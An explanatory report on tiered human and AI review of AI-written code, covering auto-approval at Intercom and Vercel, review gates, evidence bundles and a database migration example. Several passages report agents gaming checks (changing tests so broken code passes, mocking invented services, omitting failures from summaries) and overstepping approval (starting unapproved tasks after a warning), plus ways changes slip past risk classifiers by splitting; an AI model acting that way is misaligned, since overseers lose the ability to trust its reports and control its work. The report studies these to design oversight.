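The low tier saves much time only if some of its changes merge without a person reading them. Clinton supports automated review with results from Intercom, which makes customer-service software. Intercom automatically approves 19% of its pull requests, and its downtime from breaking code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled.

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes an AI reviewer that splits the job among several smaller agents, such as one that checks whether the code matches its stated purpose and another that looks for logic errors. The reviewer rejects large changes with a request to break them up. Any engineer can still request a human review. Whoever ships a change must watch it go live and is responsible for the outcome.

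Darragh Curran, Intercom's chief technology officer, gives more detail in *2×*, on the blog named after Fin, the company's AI customer-service agent. Intercom started with small bug fixes, focused improvements and the removal of old feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. Of the changes approved automatically, 86% were 20 lines or shorter. The system evaluated about 60% of all pull requests and approved 19.2% of the total, or roughly one in three of those it evaluated. According to Fin's *Webinar Q&A*, each codebase has its own list of areas where automatic approval is safe, and experts in each area are responsible for its rules. The first version used fixed rules and approved only low-risk changes such as documentation and tests.

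Automatic approval cannot explain most of the fall in downtime. Curran measured the 35% fall over 11 months, but automatic approval had been running for only a few weeks when he published the figure in April 2026. Much else had changed. Agents now wrote the code in 93.6% of pull requests, a dedicated team maintained shared instructions for them, and the company had cut its backlog of product defects by 54% since the start of the year. DX's *Doubling productivity of your engineering team using AI* reports that engineers used some of the time they saved to work on defects and on old, awkward code. Curran attributes the fall to engineers' greater attention to the design of the system. The improvement was not uniform, since the company's measure of code quality declined for a long stretch before it recovered. At most, the downtime figure suggests that automatic approval did no obvious harm in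 its first weeks.

A test at Vercel, a web-hosting company, gives more direct evidence. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, describe an AI classifier that labels each change high or low risk. Engineers could merge low-risk changes without review. They later reverted (undid) none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that were reviewed anyway. Engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, and may have picked the ones that worried them. Revert counts also leave out faults that nobody noticed. Still, with no reverts in 671, the true revert rate for unreviewed low-risk changes is probably below 0.6%.

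Vercel had decided beforehand to end the test if reverts exceeded three times their usual rate of 1.7%, rollbacks of deployed code exceeded 7.2 a week, or the team came to oppose it. None of this happened, and reviewers' load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. Reviewers raised security concerns in 27.2% of reviews, up from 6.3%, which suggests that they gave some of the attention they saved to riskier code. But they still approved about 12% of high-risk changes after hardly looking at them, much the same share as before. The one rollback that involved an incident came from a change that the classifier had marked high risk and a person had approved.

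### Whether AI authorship should raise the tier

None of the five steps depends on whether an AI wrote the change, and people disagree about whether they should. Torvalds's objection to special rules for the kernel applies here too. A double refund costs the shop the same amount whoever wrote the code. A longer wait for declared AI work would also give submitters one more reason not to disclose it. At a company like Intercom, counting AI authorship would raise the tier of nearly every change, so the tiers would do little to distinguish between changes.

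The quality figures that support tool-neutral rules are weak evidence. Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend code and 5.39% of human-written ones. But by April 2026, people were writing fewer than 7% of its pull requests, and those probably included jobs too hard for the agents. Greptile's *Lessons Learned About Coding Agents from Millions of AI-Generated PR's* calls early revert rates a sign that agents may already be competitive in serious codebases. Greptile sells AI code review, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

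The case for counting authorship rests on things a diff does not show. The submitter may not understand the code, and an agent's tests can repeat the mistakes in its code. Agents can also make mistakes on a scale that no person would. In the incident that Fin calls its biggest so far, a confused agent pushed hundreds of thousands of changes to Intercom's main codebase, and GitHub had to repair it before anyone could ship again. Speed can be a problem even when each change is sound. In *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a forum discussion among contributors to the software company Modular's open-source code, one contributor argues that additions should come slowly enough for users to try them before others build on them. That contributor mainly wants contributions to be deliberate, and another stresses ownership and commitment, but these criteria apply equally to code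 a person typed.

Most of these worries have a better remedy than a higher tier. If the submitter cannot explain a change, the verifier should send it back. If the same agent wrote the code and the tests, the team can answer "no" at the fourth step unless a person has decided what the tests must cover. A limit on open pull requests deals with speed. These rules also apply to a person who copies code from a website without understanding it. An authorship rule makes most sense temporarily, for example in the first month with a new agent, when the team does not yet know its typical mistakes.

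### The hours for a team of eight

Suppose the payments team runs more agents and now merges 200 changes a week instead of 64. It sorts them into tiers and measures how long its reviews take. Two people each spend an hour reading every high-risk change.

| Tier | Changes a week | Time per change | Hours to read all | Hours if the team reads one in ten low-risk changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 120 | 20 minutes | 40 | 4 |
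| Medium | 60 | 25 minutes | 25 | 25 |
| High | 20 | 2 × 60 minutes | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | | 105 | 69 |

Reading every change takes each of the eight team members about 13 hours a week. Reading only one in ten low-risk changes cuts that to under nine hours. That is still a lot, but it saves the team 36 hours a week without reducing the time spent on riskier changes.

In return, 108 changes a week merge without a second person reading them. If the shop's low-risk changes were as safe as Vercel's, at most about 0.6% would need reverting, or roughly 34 a year. Reading every change to prevent those reverts would take at least 55 hours per revert, even if the verifiers never missed a fault. That is a poor use of an engineer's time for spelling mistakes and misaligned buttons. But Vercel's figure comes from a codebase of websites and dashboards, and a payments team's low tier could be more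 dangerous, so the team should replace the figure with its own count once it has one.

The larger danger is a risky change placed in the low tier by mistake. If this happens once a week and the team checks one in ten low-tier changes, it would take ten weeks on average to catch one, and nine others would already have been merged. The sample is therefore better for measuring how well the team sorts its changes than for catching any particular fault. A program should pick the sample at random so that submitters cannot guess which changes somebody will read.

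The team also loses some shared knowledge. Over a year, more than 5,600 changes would merge with at most one human reader each. Each change is small, but together they could leave Grace unable to recognise parts of the checkout page that she is supposed to verify.

### How tiering goes wrong

Size limits encourage people to split changes. Fin calls this a healthy incentive, and it usually is, because small changes are easier to read and undo. Splitting becomes a problem when the parts make sense only together. An agent could replace the refund function in six changes of 20 lines each, all harmless on their own, and nobody would read the new function as a whole. Splitting work takes an agent almost no effort, so it may happen without anyone meaning to avoid review. The team can prevent this by setting the tier for the task before the agent starts and applying it to every resulting change.

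Feature flags cause a similar problem. Vercel treats disabled flags as low risk, which is reasonable while customers cannot reach the code behind them. Turning a flag on may take only one line, but that change should get the same tier as all the code it activates.

Lists of sensitive files go out of date. At Vercel, any change to a file with a protected owner needs human review, regardless of the classifier's result. If the shop had such a list and Elena moved the refund function to a new file, the next change to the function might pass as low risk. Kang recommends reviewing the list every quarter, but at 200 changes a week, the team would merge about 2,600 between reviews. Putting unlisted files in the medium tier by default is safer, because a gap in the list then adds some reading time instead of letting a risky change through. Changes to the list itself belong in the high tier. Anthropic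 avoids part of the problem because it requires strict human approval for entire codebases, as Clinton notes.

The agent that wrote a change should not choose that change's tier. An agent working from the false assumption that an order can have only one refund will probably describe its work as a minor correction and label it low risk. Kang bars agents from approving their own deployments, but concedes that the rules fail when the information about a task is wrong and nothing marks it as uncertain. Vercel uses a separate AI model, which must quote lines from the diff before it labels a change. But that model also reads the submitter's title and description, and it chooses "low" when it finds no evidence of risk. It marks 92% of security changes as high risk, so about one in twelve could merge unread unless another rule stops it. Products like Cursor carry the same danger. Farrag and Saber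 found that Cursor's documentation describes an agent that approves changes below a set risk threshold.

Fixed rules limit the damage from a wrong label. Vercel treats every change to 100 or more files as high risk without using the model. The payments team can use its list of files to set a minimum tier, and let an agent only raise it. A change to the refund function would then go to Chloe and Dan even if the agent had described it as a spelling correction.

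## Placing the review gates from first request to release

The payments team's tiers determine how much checking a change gets, but not when the checking happens. Kang's rules require one approval before any code is written, but only for the riskiest tasks. A team can also place gates at other points between the first request and the release.

Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, published in August 2026, describes a full sequence of gates for the software development lifecycle (SDLC), the path from an idea to running software. Each stage ends with a document or result that somebody approves, and the next stage starts from it. The playbook's running example is an insurer that wants customers to see the status of their claims online. This teaching example explains how the gates should work, but it is not evidence that they work in practice.

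| Gate | Question it settles | Who decides | What they need | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | Is this problem worth solving? | Product owner | A page on the problem, the desired outcome, the constraints and any open questions | The proposal closes |
| Specification | Would this solve the problem within company policy? | Product owner, who consults a technical lead on riskier work | Requirements, a design and a list of concerns | The specification goes back for changes and engineers don't start |
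| Plan | Is this a sound way to build it? | Engineer, or a tech lead or architect for riskier work | Files to change, order of work, risks and tests | The agent revises the plan, with no code to undo |
| Pull request | Does the code do what the plan intended, at an acceptable risk? | Code owner | The diff, test results and review findings | The submitter or agent fixes the code |
| Release | May this version go to customers now? | Release manager | A change ticket for that version | The release stops, with instructions for getting approval |

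### The insurer's claims panel

In Anthropic's example, J. Ortiz works in claims operations, where staff spend about a third of their call time telling customers where their claims are. Ortiz describes the problem to Claude, which asks about users and constraints and then writes a short file called intent.md. Its constraints are that the customer portal must not handle any new personal data and that customers must log in the way they do now. It leaves open whether loss adjusters from other companies need access. The product owner, who decides what the portal should do, accepts the file by merging it or refuses it by closing the review.

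Claude then drafts the specification, spec.md, for the product owner to review. One of the four requirements in Anthropic's example is that the status customers see must be at most 60 seconds old. Claude also lists three concerns, each with a named owner:

- Loss adjusters have no portal accounts, so the draft leaves them out. The security team owns this concern.
- The portal's design rules call for a date beside every status, but the brand rules forbid presenting a payment date as a commitment. Claude proposes the label "Estimated date" and refers the conflict to compliance.
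- Claims-core, the older system that holds the claims, allows only 50 requests a second. The panel will cache each answer, meaning that it keeps the answer for 60 seconds before asking again, but nobody has tested whether that is enough. The claims-core team owns this one.

The product owner settles each concern with the person responsible for it before engineers see the specification. A product owner can judge whether the panel solves Ortiz's problem, but probably not whether it would overload claims-core.

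The playbook's design stage requires a person to decide whether work moves on to building. But in its maintenance stage, agents can start work from a bug ticket or an alert, and an automatic check or a second AI decides between stages whether to continue or call a person. A company that adopts both stages has to choose which rule applies when an alert leads to a new specification. The design rule is safer, since an automatic check can't judge whether customers want the change.

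The plan comes next. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* explains that the company's coding agent can read the codebase but can't edit any files until the engineer accepts a plan. The insurer's plan is less than a page long. It names three files, sets the order of the work, and lists under risks the limit of 50 requests a second and the need for the panel to cache. Anthropic recommends revising a plan until an engineer who never saw the conversation could build the change from it. This test is demanding but useful because, as *Waypoint* (2026) warns, people can trust an agent's plan too readily or fail to see what code it will lead to.

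Approving a plan also takes less effort than approving each step. The technology company Zup built a coding agent with a mode in which a person confirms every file edit and command. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that approval modes increased safety but caused delay and friction. Zup added a planning mode that let users change or reject the whole approach before the agent acted.

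Once the agent has built the panel, an AI reviewer compares the pull request with the specification and the plan. In Anthropic's example, it reports two important faults. An error path writes the policyholder's name to the logs, and the panel fetches the claim's status on every redraw, although the plan requires a cache.

The missing cache would be hard to spot from the code alone, because fetching the latest status on each redraw looks reasonable and the limit of 50 requests a second belongs to a different system, claims-core. A reviewer who had the plan could check the code for the cache it called for, without already knowing about claims-core. The tests in the plan would have passed without the cache, because they only cover the four possible claim states and compare a screenshot with the approved design. With the cache, claims-core could serve about 3,000 claims on screen at once (50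 × 60), if the requests were evenly spread. Without it, 50 panels that each redrew once a second would use up the whole limit.

The engineer who accepted the plan could have made the fault even easier to catch by asking for a test that counts requests. Anthropic advises updating the plan in the same commit whenever the work departs from it. This keeps the record accurate, but an agent that left out the cache could also delete the line that required it, and the reviewer would then find no mismatch. Any change to the plan's risks or tests should therefore need approval from whoever accepted the plan.

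The code owner decides whether to approve the pull request, and the AI reviewer's findings alone don't approve or block it. According to the August playbook, the agent that wrote the code can't approve it. Anthropic's later lesson on the same stage corrects this, because GitHub can count a bot's approval unless the platform's settings require a person's.

The final gate is the hold before release. In Anthropic's *Hooks as approval gates*, the agent can release freely to the development environment. For staging, the engineer confirms the release, or the approved merge counts as confirmation. For the live system, the release manager must have approved a change ticket for exactly that version, so approval for Monday's version does not cover Tuesday's fix. Without that ticket, a script blocks the release and returns instructions for requesting one. Returning to the previous version needs no new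 approval, because Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment* treats it as a procedure that people approved in advance. That is reasonable for a claims panel, which only displays information, but restoring old refund code could bring back the fault that the new version fixed.

### Early gates when prototypes take hours

A plan is easier to change than a finished panel because it only requires editing a document, not rewriting and retesting code. Early documents are also short. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners and examined specifications in 266 public repositories. The median length ranged from about 290 to 1,745 words depending on the tool, or roughly one and a half to nine minutes of reading at 200 words a minute. One interviewee said of an agent changing a thousand lines at once, "I'm not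 reading it".

Early documents often need correcting. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied nine of their own projects, including software and books, in which they had to approve each stage before the next could begin. In 15 of the 20 documents with surviving reports, including all four specifications, an AI reviewer's first check found at least one blocking fault. Common faults were technical claims without proof and tests that would not run as written. However, Abdo and Brom could not establish how many of the reported faults were real, and they had designed the workflow themselves.

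Evidence that early documents improve the finished software is weaker. Most practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues found agents more reliable when working from specifications, but could not separate this benefit from improvements in the AI models. One team reported on Reddit that working from specifications took about twice as long and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. After months of use, the team "couldn't prove it improved the code". Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may come from developers working out what they want before they hand over the task. If so, a specification that the agent drafts and nobody reads closely would bring little of that benefit.

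Some of Anthropic's engineers have moved away from writing documents early in a project. Fung (2026), who directs engineering for Claude Code, recalls in *Running an AI-native engineering org* that a six-month roadmap was out of date by the third month. The team now does few product reviews. It discusses designs in pull requests or prototypes, gives the prototypes to colleagues and acts on their feedback. This is a lighter process than the playbook recommends to large companies, though the team still wants experts to review legal questions and security-sensitive code.

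As a rough guide, an early review saves time on average if *p* × *h* is greater than *r*, where *r* is the hours the review takes, *p* is the probability that it finds a serious mistake, and *h* is the hours of rework it saves when it finds one. A four-hour design review that could prevent 120 hours of rework breaks even if it finds a serious mistake in one project in 30. If an agent can rebuild the feature in six hours, the same review has to find one in two projects out of three to break even, while a ten-minute reading of the plan has to find one in only one project in 36. Fast coding therefore weakens the case for long design reviews much more than the case for reading a short plan.

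The calculation leaves out the harm a mistake could do after release. A prototype would soon show whether colleagues find the label "Estimated date" confusing. It probably would not show that claims-core fails when thousands of customers log in at once, or that the panel writes names to a log. Early review is still worthwhile for faults that a prototype would not reveal and for faults that could cause irreversible harm.

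Anthropic has loosened one of its early gates, the project security review, which it designed to find problems before long, expensive coding began. According to Clinton, the company first had Claude compare each project's design document with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It then gave Claude access to company policies, past decisions and information about related systems, which helped fill gaps in the documents. Once the security team was confident in Claude's risk ratings, it let teams approve their own projects if Claude rated the launch as low risk. Clinton now considers detailed architectural review "a less critical gate" because teams can build several prototypes of a major feature in hours. The company's hard gate for code comes later, at the testing stage.

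The change saved most of the application security team's time, but Clinton doesn't report how often Claude rates a risky project as low risk. The project team writes the document and benefits from a low rating, so the information from elsewhere in the company is an important safeguard. Later gates must also catch what the early one misses. Automated code review may well find a way to steal data, but the decision about whether the product should collect that data at all should come earlier.

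The payments team can use its tiers to decide where to put early gates. Low-tier changes can go straight to a pull request, and for medium-tier changes the submitter can accept the agent's plan. For high-tier changes, one of the two verifiers should accept the plan before the agent writes any code, and the other should review only the finished code. Many practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues skipped specifications for small tasks and bugs. The double-refund fix was both small and a bug fix, so a rule based on size or type would have exempted it from early review.

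### A mortgage lender's gates

Holland's *Building an Agentic SDLC in a Regulated Enterprise* describes six gates at CMG Financial, a large American mortgage lender: Intake, Requirements, Design, Development, user acceptance testing and Released. The product owner uses the optional Design gate when the work affects how users interact with the product. In user acceptance testing, people check that the finished software does what the business asked for.

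A product owner describes the desired outcome, and an engineer accepts the request or rejects it with feedback. A rejected request returns to the product owner and the Requirements gate. Holland's *The Daily Development Cycle* also requires the engineer to approve a test plan and an implementation plan before the agent writes code. For a new system, an architect has to approve the choice of technology first. According to Holland's *Initiative Planning*, the agent's commands for requesting servers and listing the first coding tasks will not run without that approval.

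At both CMG and Anthropic, people decide what to build, how to build it and whether to accept the code. Holland explains that CMG involves architects and infrastructure staff because they are accountable for matters such as security and disaster recovery, not because AI could not write the documents.

Both sequences also have a human sign-off near the end. CMG's acceptance testing checks whether the software does what the business wanted, while Anthropic's release manager decides whether a version may go live. The insurer's product owner makes no formal decision after approving the specification, so Ortiz might not see the working panel before customers do. The insurer would benefit from adding an acceptance test.

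CMG does not send all work through every gate. *What Enterprise Agentic Coding Actually Requires* reports that in Holland, defects found during acceptance testing go straight back to development because the original feature has already passed the earlier gates. Engineering tasks such as maintenance skip the product owner and count as accepted from the start. This saves time on routine work, but an engineer could label a customer-visible change as maintenance, and the product owner would not see it first.

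On one new project, the median time from accepting a request to having a pull request ready fell from 55 hours to 1.3 hours in two weeks. Holland attributes this to the team getting better at defining what it wanted. But the measurement starts after the request passes the Requirements gate, so it leaves out the time people spent clarifying the requirements.

### Signs that a gate is in the wrong place

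If reviewers at a gate never reject anything, the work may be careful, or the review may come too late for rejection to be practical. Holland describes engineers who build an application on their own laptops and then ask architects to approve choices they have already made. Anthropic's playbook tracks the share of intent files that the product owner accepts. If that share stays at 100% for months, the team should check whether the product owner ever asks for changes.

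Approvals also mean little if nobody reads the document. Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only partly or had other AI agents review them. In the public repositories, 98.3% of specification files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on particular lines. People may have discussed the files elsewhere, but a specification file is weak evidence of a review gate. OpenSpec, the tool that produced most of the files, does not require approval.

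A reviewer that nearly always objects is not much more useful. In the work that Abdo and Brom studied, the AI reviewer found no defects in only five of 111 reports, although its instructions described finding none as the usual result. People who receive that many objections may stop separating the serious ones from the rest.

Another sign is work that starts before approval, which a team can detect by comparing the approval time with that of the first code commit. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) found that in student projects built with AI agents, 14% of specifications entered the codebase in the same commit as the code they described. In one project, 13 of the 17 specifications were eight-word placeholders. The students may have written some of the specifications committed with their code first, but nobody could have approved those in the repository before the coding began. Prototypes are a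 fair exception if the team discards them or puts them through the gates they missed before turning them into products.

A vague approval can have the same effect as none, so an approval should identify exactly what it covers, as the insurer's release ticket does by naming a version. During one of Abdo and Brom's book revisions, the agent asked whether to keep or replace a chapter's figures. It took an unclear reply as consent and added four tasks to a list the authors had already approved. An AI reviewer warned that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the agent edited them and started work within two minutes. The authors later ordered it to undo the replacement.

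Repeating a review is also a sign of a badly placed gate, unless the document has changed substantially since the last review. Abdo and Brom's workflow called for one AI review of each document, but in three projects the agent ordered 30 further reviews after earlier ones had reported no blocking faults. These further reviews used about half of the reviewer's tokens. Six of them did report a blocking fault, but the documents had changed in the meantime, so the revisions may have introduced some of those faults.

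Reviewers asked about the insurer's cache at three gates: whether a cache would be enough, whether the plan included one, and whether the code did. If the code owner had asked whether customers needed the panel at all, that would have reopened the product owner's decision. CMG reduces repetition by attaching to each pull request a report of how the agent checked every requirement. If the evidence in the report is reliable, the reviewer can then concentrate on whether the approach makes sense.

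## Setting the evidence a change must bring to review

The report that CMG attaches to each pull request saves time only if the reviewer can rely on its evidence. A team therefore has to decide what evidence each type of change needs for review, and which results would lead the verifier to refuse the change. The required tests, logs, rollback plans and other artefacts make up the evidence bundle for that type of change.

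### What reviewers ask for

The survey by Rahman and colleagues is the most detailed account of what reviewers want. Of its 239 respondents, 78% had reviewed at least ten pull requests they considered AI-written, and 49% had reviewed more than 40. They rated how likely they were to accept eight types of change without further explanation if CI had passed. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

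| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactor | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Respondents were less willing to accept unexplained code from an AI than from a person, and the drop was largest for refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does. About half would accept an unexplained refactor from a person and a fifth would accept one from an AI. Existing tests may not cover everything the old code did, so a reviewer who accepts a refactor without an explanation is partly trusting the submitter that the code still does the same thing. Few respondents would accept unexplained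 security-sensitive code from anybody, so the drop there could only be small.

Most respondents would still accept AI-written tests without an explanation. This is riskier than it looks, because the team will later use those tests as evidence for other changes. One respondent stopped skimming generated tests after finding that they often invent data or miss important cases "while making coverage look perfect" (coverage is the share of the code that the tests run).

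Respondents also chose from a list of conditions that an AI-written change must meet before they review it in detail. The most common choice was passing tests (66.5%), followed by a clear description or intent (56.9%) and evidence that a known person would maintain the code (41.8%). Only 19.2% applied the same criteria whoever had written the change.

The most common reason respondents gave for postponing or skipping a review was a vague or generic AI-written description (64.9%). They also cited very large changes that nobody had split up (51.0%), missing tests for changed behaviour (51.0%), unfamiliar code without context (46.4%), CI failures that nobody had tried to fix (39.7%) and submitters who had ignored earlier comments (33.9%).

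Respondents gave more weight to evidence about the change than to the submitter's reputation. When the submitter was new to a project, 81.2% gave a lot of weight to testing evidence beyond "it works for me", compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile. Respondents were also asked to propose one rule for their own team. Of the 171 who gave a usable answer, a third wanted the required evidence to depend on the type of change, rather than a general demand for tests.

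The gaps between human-written and AI-written changes probably overstate the effect of authorship. The question about AI always came second, which invited a comparison, and it placed more emphasis on a human's explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as upper bounds. Respondents were also volunteers, many from well-known open-source projects. The survey is a better guide to what a team should ask for than to how much stricter it should be with AI. It also does not establish whether the evidence reviewers ask for reduces faults.

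### Why passing tests are not enough

Passing tests were the most popular entry condition, but they can mislead. Sound tests can miss a requirement, as the insurer's tests did with the cache. Tests written by an agent can repeat the agent's misunderstanding, as the test for the double-refund fix did.

Other tests check almost nothing. Programmers often replace an outside service with a mock, a stand-in that gives fixed answers, so that tests run quickly and don't spend real money. If the mock for the shop's payment company always answers "paid", a test that looks only for that answer will pass even if the function refunds ten times the right amount. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts by developers on Reddit and Hacker News. One developer described an agent that had invented external services and then mocked them, so its tests confirmed a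 connection to something that did not exist. Others reported seeing agents change tests to let broken code pass. These are anecdotes from 2025 or earlier and don't show how often agents do this now.

*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written patches that passed automated tests. The patches were for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests to grade each solution. Four maintainers of three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The estimate of about half is adjusted for inconsistency among the maintainers.

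METR made the adjustment by mixing in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50% on the adjusted scale. On that scale, the models' scores from maintainers averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to damage elsewhere in the project and failure to solve the problem. The agents had not written the grading tests, so the result cannot be explained by an agent repeating its own misunderstanding in the tests. Tests that an agent writes for its own code would probably be even weaker evidence.

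Failing the tests was more informative than passing them. The maintainers also looked at 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. The sample is small, but it suggests that a team can usually send back a change that fails good tests without reading it, while a change that passes still needs other checks.

The five models in the study date from mid-2024 to September 2025, and later models would probably do better. The agents also had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a submitter can normally revise after a reviewer objects. An earlier comparison by METR covered one model and 18 tasks, and METR's own staff reviewed the work. The human solutions to those tasks averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

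### Evidence for six types of change

Respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey suggested many kinds of evidence, including benchmarks, screenshots, threat models and rollback plans. The table groups such evidence into bundles for six common types of change. A change that belongs to two types needs both bundles.

| Type of change | Evidence | What it shows | What it cannot show | Who produces it |
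|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, plus the existing tests | The reported fault is gone, and nothing the tests cover has broken | Whether related cases work | The submitter chooses the case from the bug report, and CI runs the test on both versions |
| Refactor | Unchanged tests, plus old and new outputs for the same recorded inputs | Behaviour is the same for those inputs | Behaviour for inputs nobody recorded | The verifier chooses the inputs, and CI compares the outputs |
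| Database migration | A rehearsal on a full-size copy, counts before and after, and a rehearsed rollback | How long it takes, whether data survives and whether the team can go back | Delays under live traffic | The submitter runs it, and the database's owner supplies the copy |
| Performance | Repeated measurements of both versions on the same machine | The speed-up for that workload, if it exceeds the normal variation between runs | The effect on other workloads | The code owner chooses the workload, and CI measures |
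| Access control | A list of who gains or loses access, with tests of requests the system must refuse | The listed people can do only what they should | Ways in that nobody listed | A security engineer writes the list, and the agent can write the tests |
| Interface | Screenshots before and after, plus a check with a keyboard and a screen reader | How the page looks and whether people can operate it in those ways | Whether customers understand it | The submitter makes them, and a designer or product owner looks at them |

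The bug-fix bundle follows SWE-bench's method. According to the research group Epoch AI, each solution must pass both the tests that failed before the original fix and the tests that already passed. Running the new test on the old code takes seconds and exposes many empty tests, because a test that checks nothing will pass on both versions. This check would not have caught the fault in the double-refund fix, whose test failed before the change and passed after it, because the fault was in a case nobody had thought to test.

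The last column separates producing the evidence from choosing the cases. An agent can do most of the work of writing tests, taking measurements and collecting logs, but a person who knows the customers or the system should choose the cases. The results should come directly from CI, on settings the agent cannot change, because an agent's summary of a test run may leave out a failure.

A low-tier change needs much less evidence than this. A spelling correction, for example, needs only passing CI and one clear sentence describing the change. If the form required more, submitters would learn to have their agents fill it in, and reviewers would get more of the generic descriptions that already lead them to put reviews off.

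### Acceptance criteria

Evidence helps a verifier only if somebody has decided what it must show. An acceptance criterion is a checkable condition that the team sets before work starts, along with the result that means the change is refused.

"Refunds should be reliable" is a hope, because no test could settle it. For the double-refund fix, the team could have written:

- If a customer presses the button twice for one return, the shop pays once.
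- If a customer returns two items from one order a week apart, the shop pays for both.
- If the shop pays the wrong number of times in either case, the change goes back.

An agent could easily have turned these lines into tests. Remembering that customers return items separately was harder, so Chloe should see the criteria before the agent starts. For a high-tier change, the criteria belong in the plan that one of the two verifiers accepts.

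Writing the criteria first also keeps the team's wish to finish from swaying its judgment. If a new version of the checkout page is 8% slower, a team that has spent a week on it will find reasons to accept the slowdown. If it had agreed on a 5% limit beforehand, it would at least have to admit that it was changing its mind. Vercel similarly decided in advance which revert rate would end its test of unreviewed merging.

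Criteria should describe what the software does and leave open how. OpenAI, writing about faults in coding benchmarks, warns that tests from real pull requests can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one specific change rather than every valid solution. A criterion that the refund function must call a particular helper would fail a simpler solution that refunds customers correctly. An exception is a limit that another system imposes, such as the 50 requests a second that claims-core allows.

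As with the plan, a criterion should change only if whoever accepted it approves. If evidence for a criterion is missing, the verifier should treat the criterion as failed. Otherwise, submitters will learn to leave out unfavorable results.

### A migration from refusal to approval

After the double refunds, the payments team decides that the refund function should recognise repeats by the ID of the customer's request instead of the order number. Each request will have its own ID, and pressing the button twice will send the same ID again. The refunds table therefore needs a new ID column and a rule that no two refunds share an ID. Changing a database's structure like this is called a migration, and here it belongs in the high tier.

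Rahman and colleagues quote a survey respondent who wanted every AI-written migration to come with an explain plan, the sample table size and a rollback note. An explain plan describes how the database will carry out a query, such as how many rows it will read. Chloe uses all three when she sets five criteria and accepts the plan. Farid gives the task to an agent and submits the result, and Dan checks the evidence.

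The description of the first submission reads "Adds request IDs to refunds. All tests pass. Fully reversible." CI had run the migration on a test table of 200 refunds in a hundredth of a second. Dan knows that the live table has 12 million refunds, 60,000 times as many, so at the same speed the migration would take ten minutes. The migration does everything in one step and locks the table until it finishes. At 30 refunds a minute, about 300 customers would be stuck waiting. Dan sends the submission back within five minutes, without reading the rest of the code.

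Farid now runs the migration on a copy of the live table, with names and card details removed, and it stops with an error. The agent had used order numbers as IDs for old refunds, but the 12 million refunds belong to only 11.9 million orders, so 100,000 of them repeat an ID that another refund already has. The agent's code assumed that no order had more than one refund. Each order in the test table had exactly one, so CI could not have exposed the mistake.

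In the second submission, old refunds get an ID based on their refund number. The migration fills in 10,000 IDs at a time. Each batch takes half a second and is followed by a half-second pause, so the 1,200 batches take 20 minutes, during which refunds can continue. But Farid also rehearses the rollback, and it fails. The agent had made the new column compulsory, and the old refund function leaves it empty, so the database rejects every refund that the old function tries to record. If the release had gone wrong, restoring the old code would have stopped all refunds.

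The third submission lets the column stay empty. A separate change will make the column required two weeks later, once nobody expects to need the old code.

| Criterion | First submission | Second submission | Third submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund waits more than 2 seconds | About 10 minutes | 0.6 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| No two refunds share a request ID | 100,000 repeats, found on the copy | None | None |
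| The number and total value of refunds stay the same | No evidence | Same | Same |
| Finding a repeat reads at most 10 rows | No evidence | 1 row | 1 row |
| The old code still works afterwards | No evidence | Fails | Works |

Dan and Chloe then read the code, knowing that it works on as much data as the shop has. No customers were using the copy, so waits could be longer on the live system. Farid adds a check that pauses the migration if any refund waits more than two seconds.

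### Changes too large to read

Dan and Chloe could read Farid's migration because it was short. Agents can produce far more code than anybody will read, so some teams limit the size of a change. Baltes et al. quote a developer whose colleagues would not review a pull request unless it was "less than 500 LOC" (lines of code). Other teams had submitters review their own changes first or walk a colleague through the code. The 500-line figure is arbitrary, but a limit adds little work when an agent can divide the task, as long as the parts keep the tier of the whole.

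Some changes cannot be divided so easily. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes and leaks. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how up to 64 agents at a time, running on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, translated 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so this account comes from people with an interest in the port's success.

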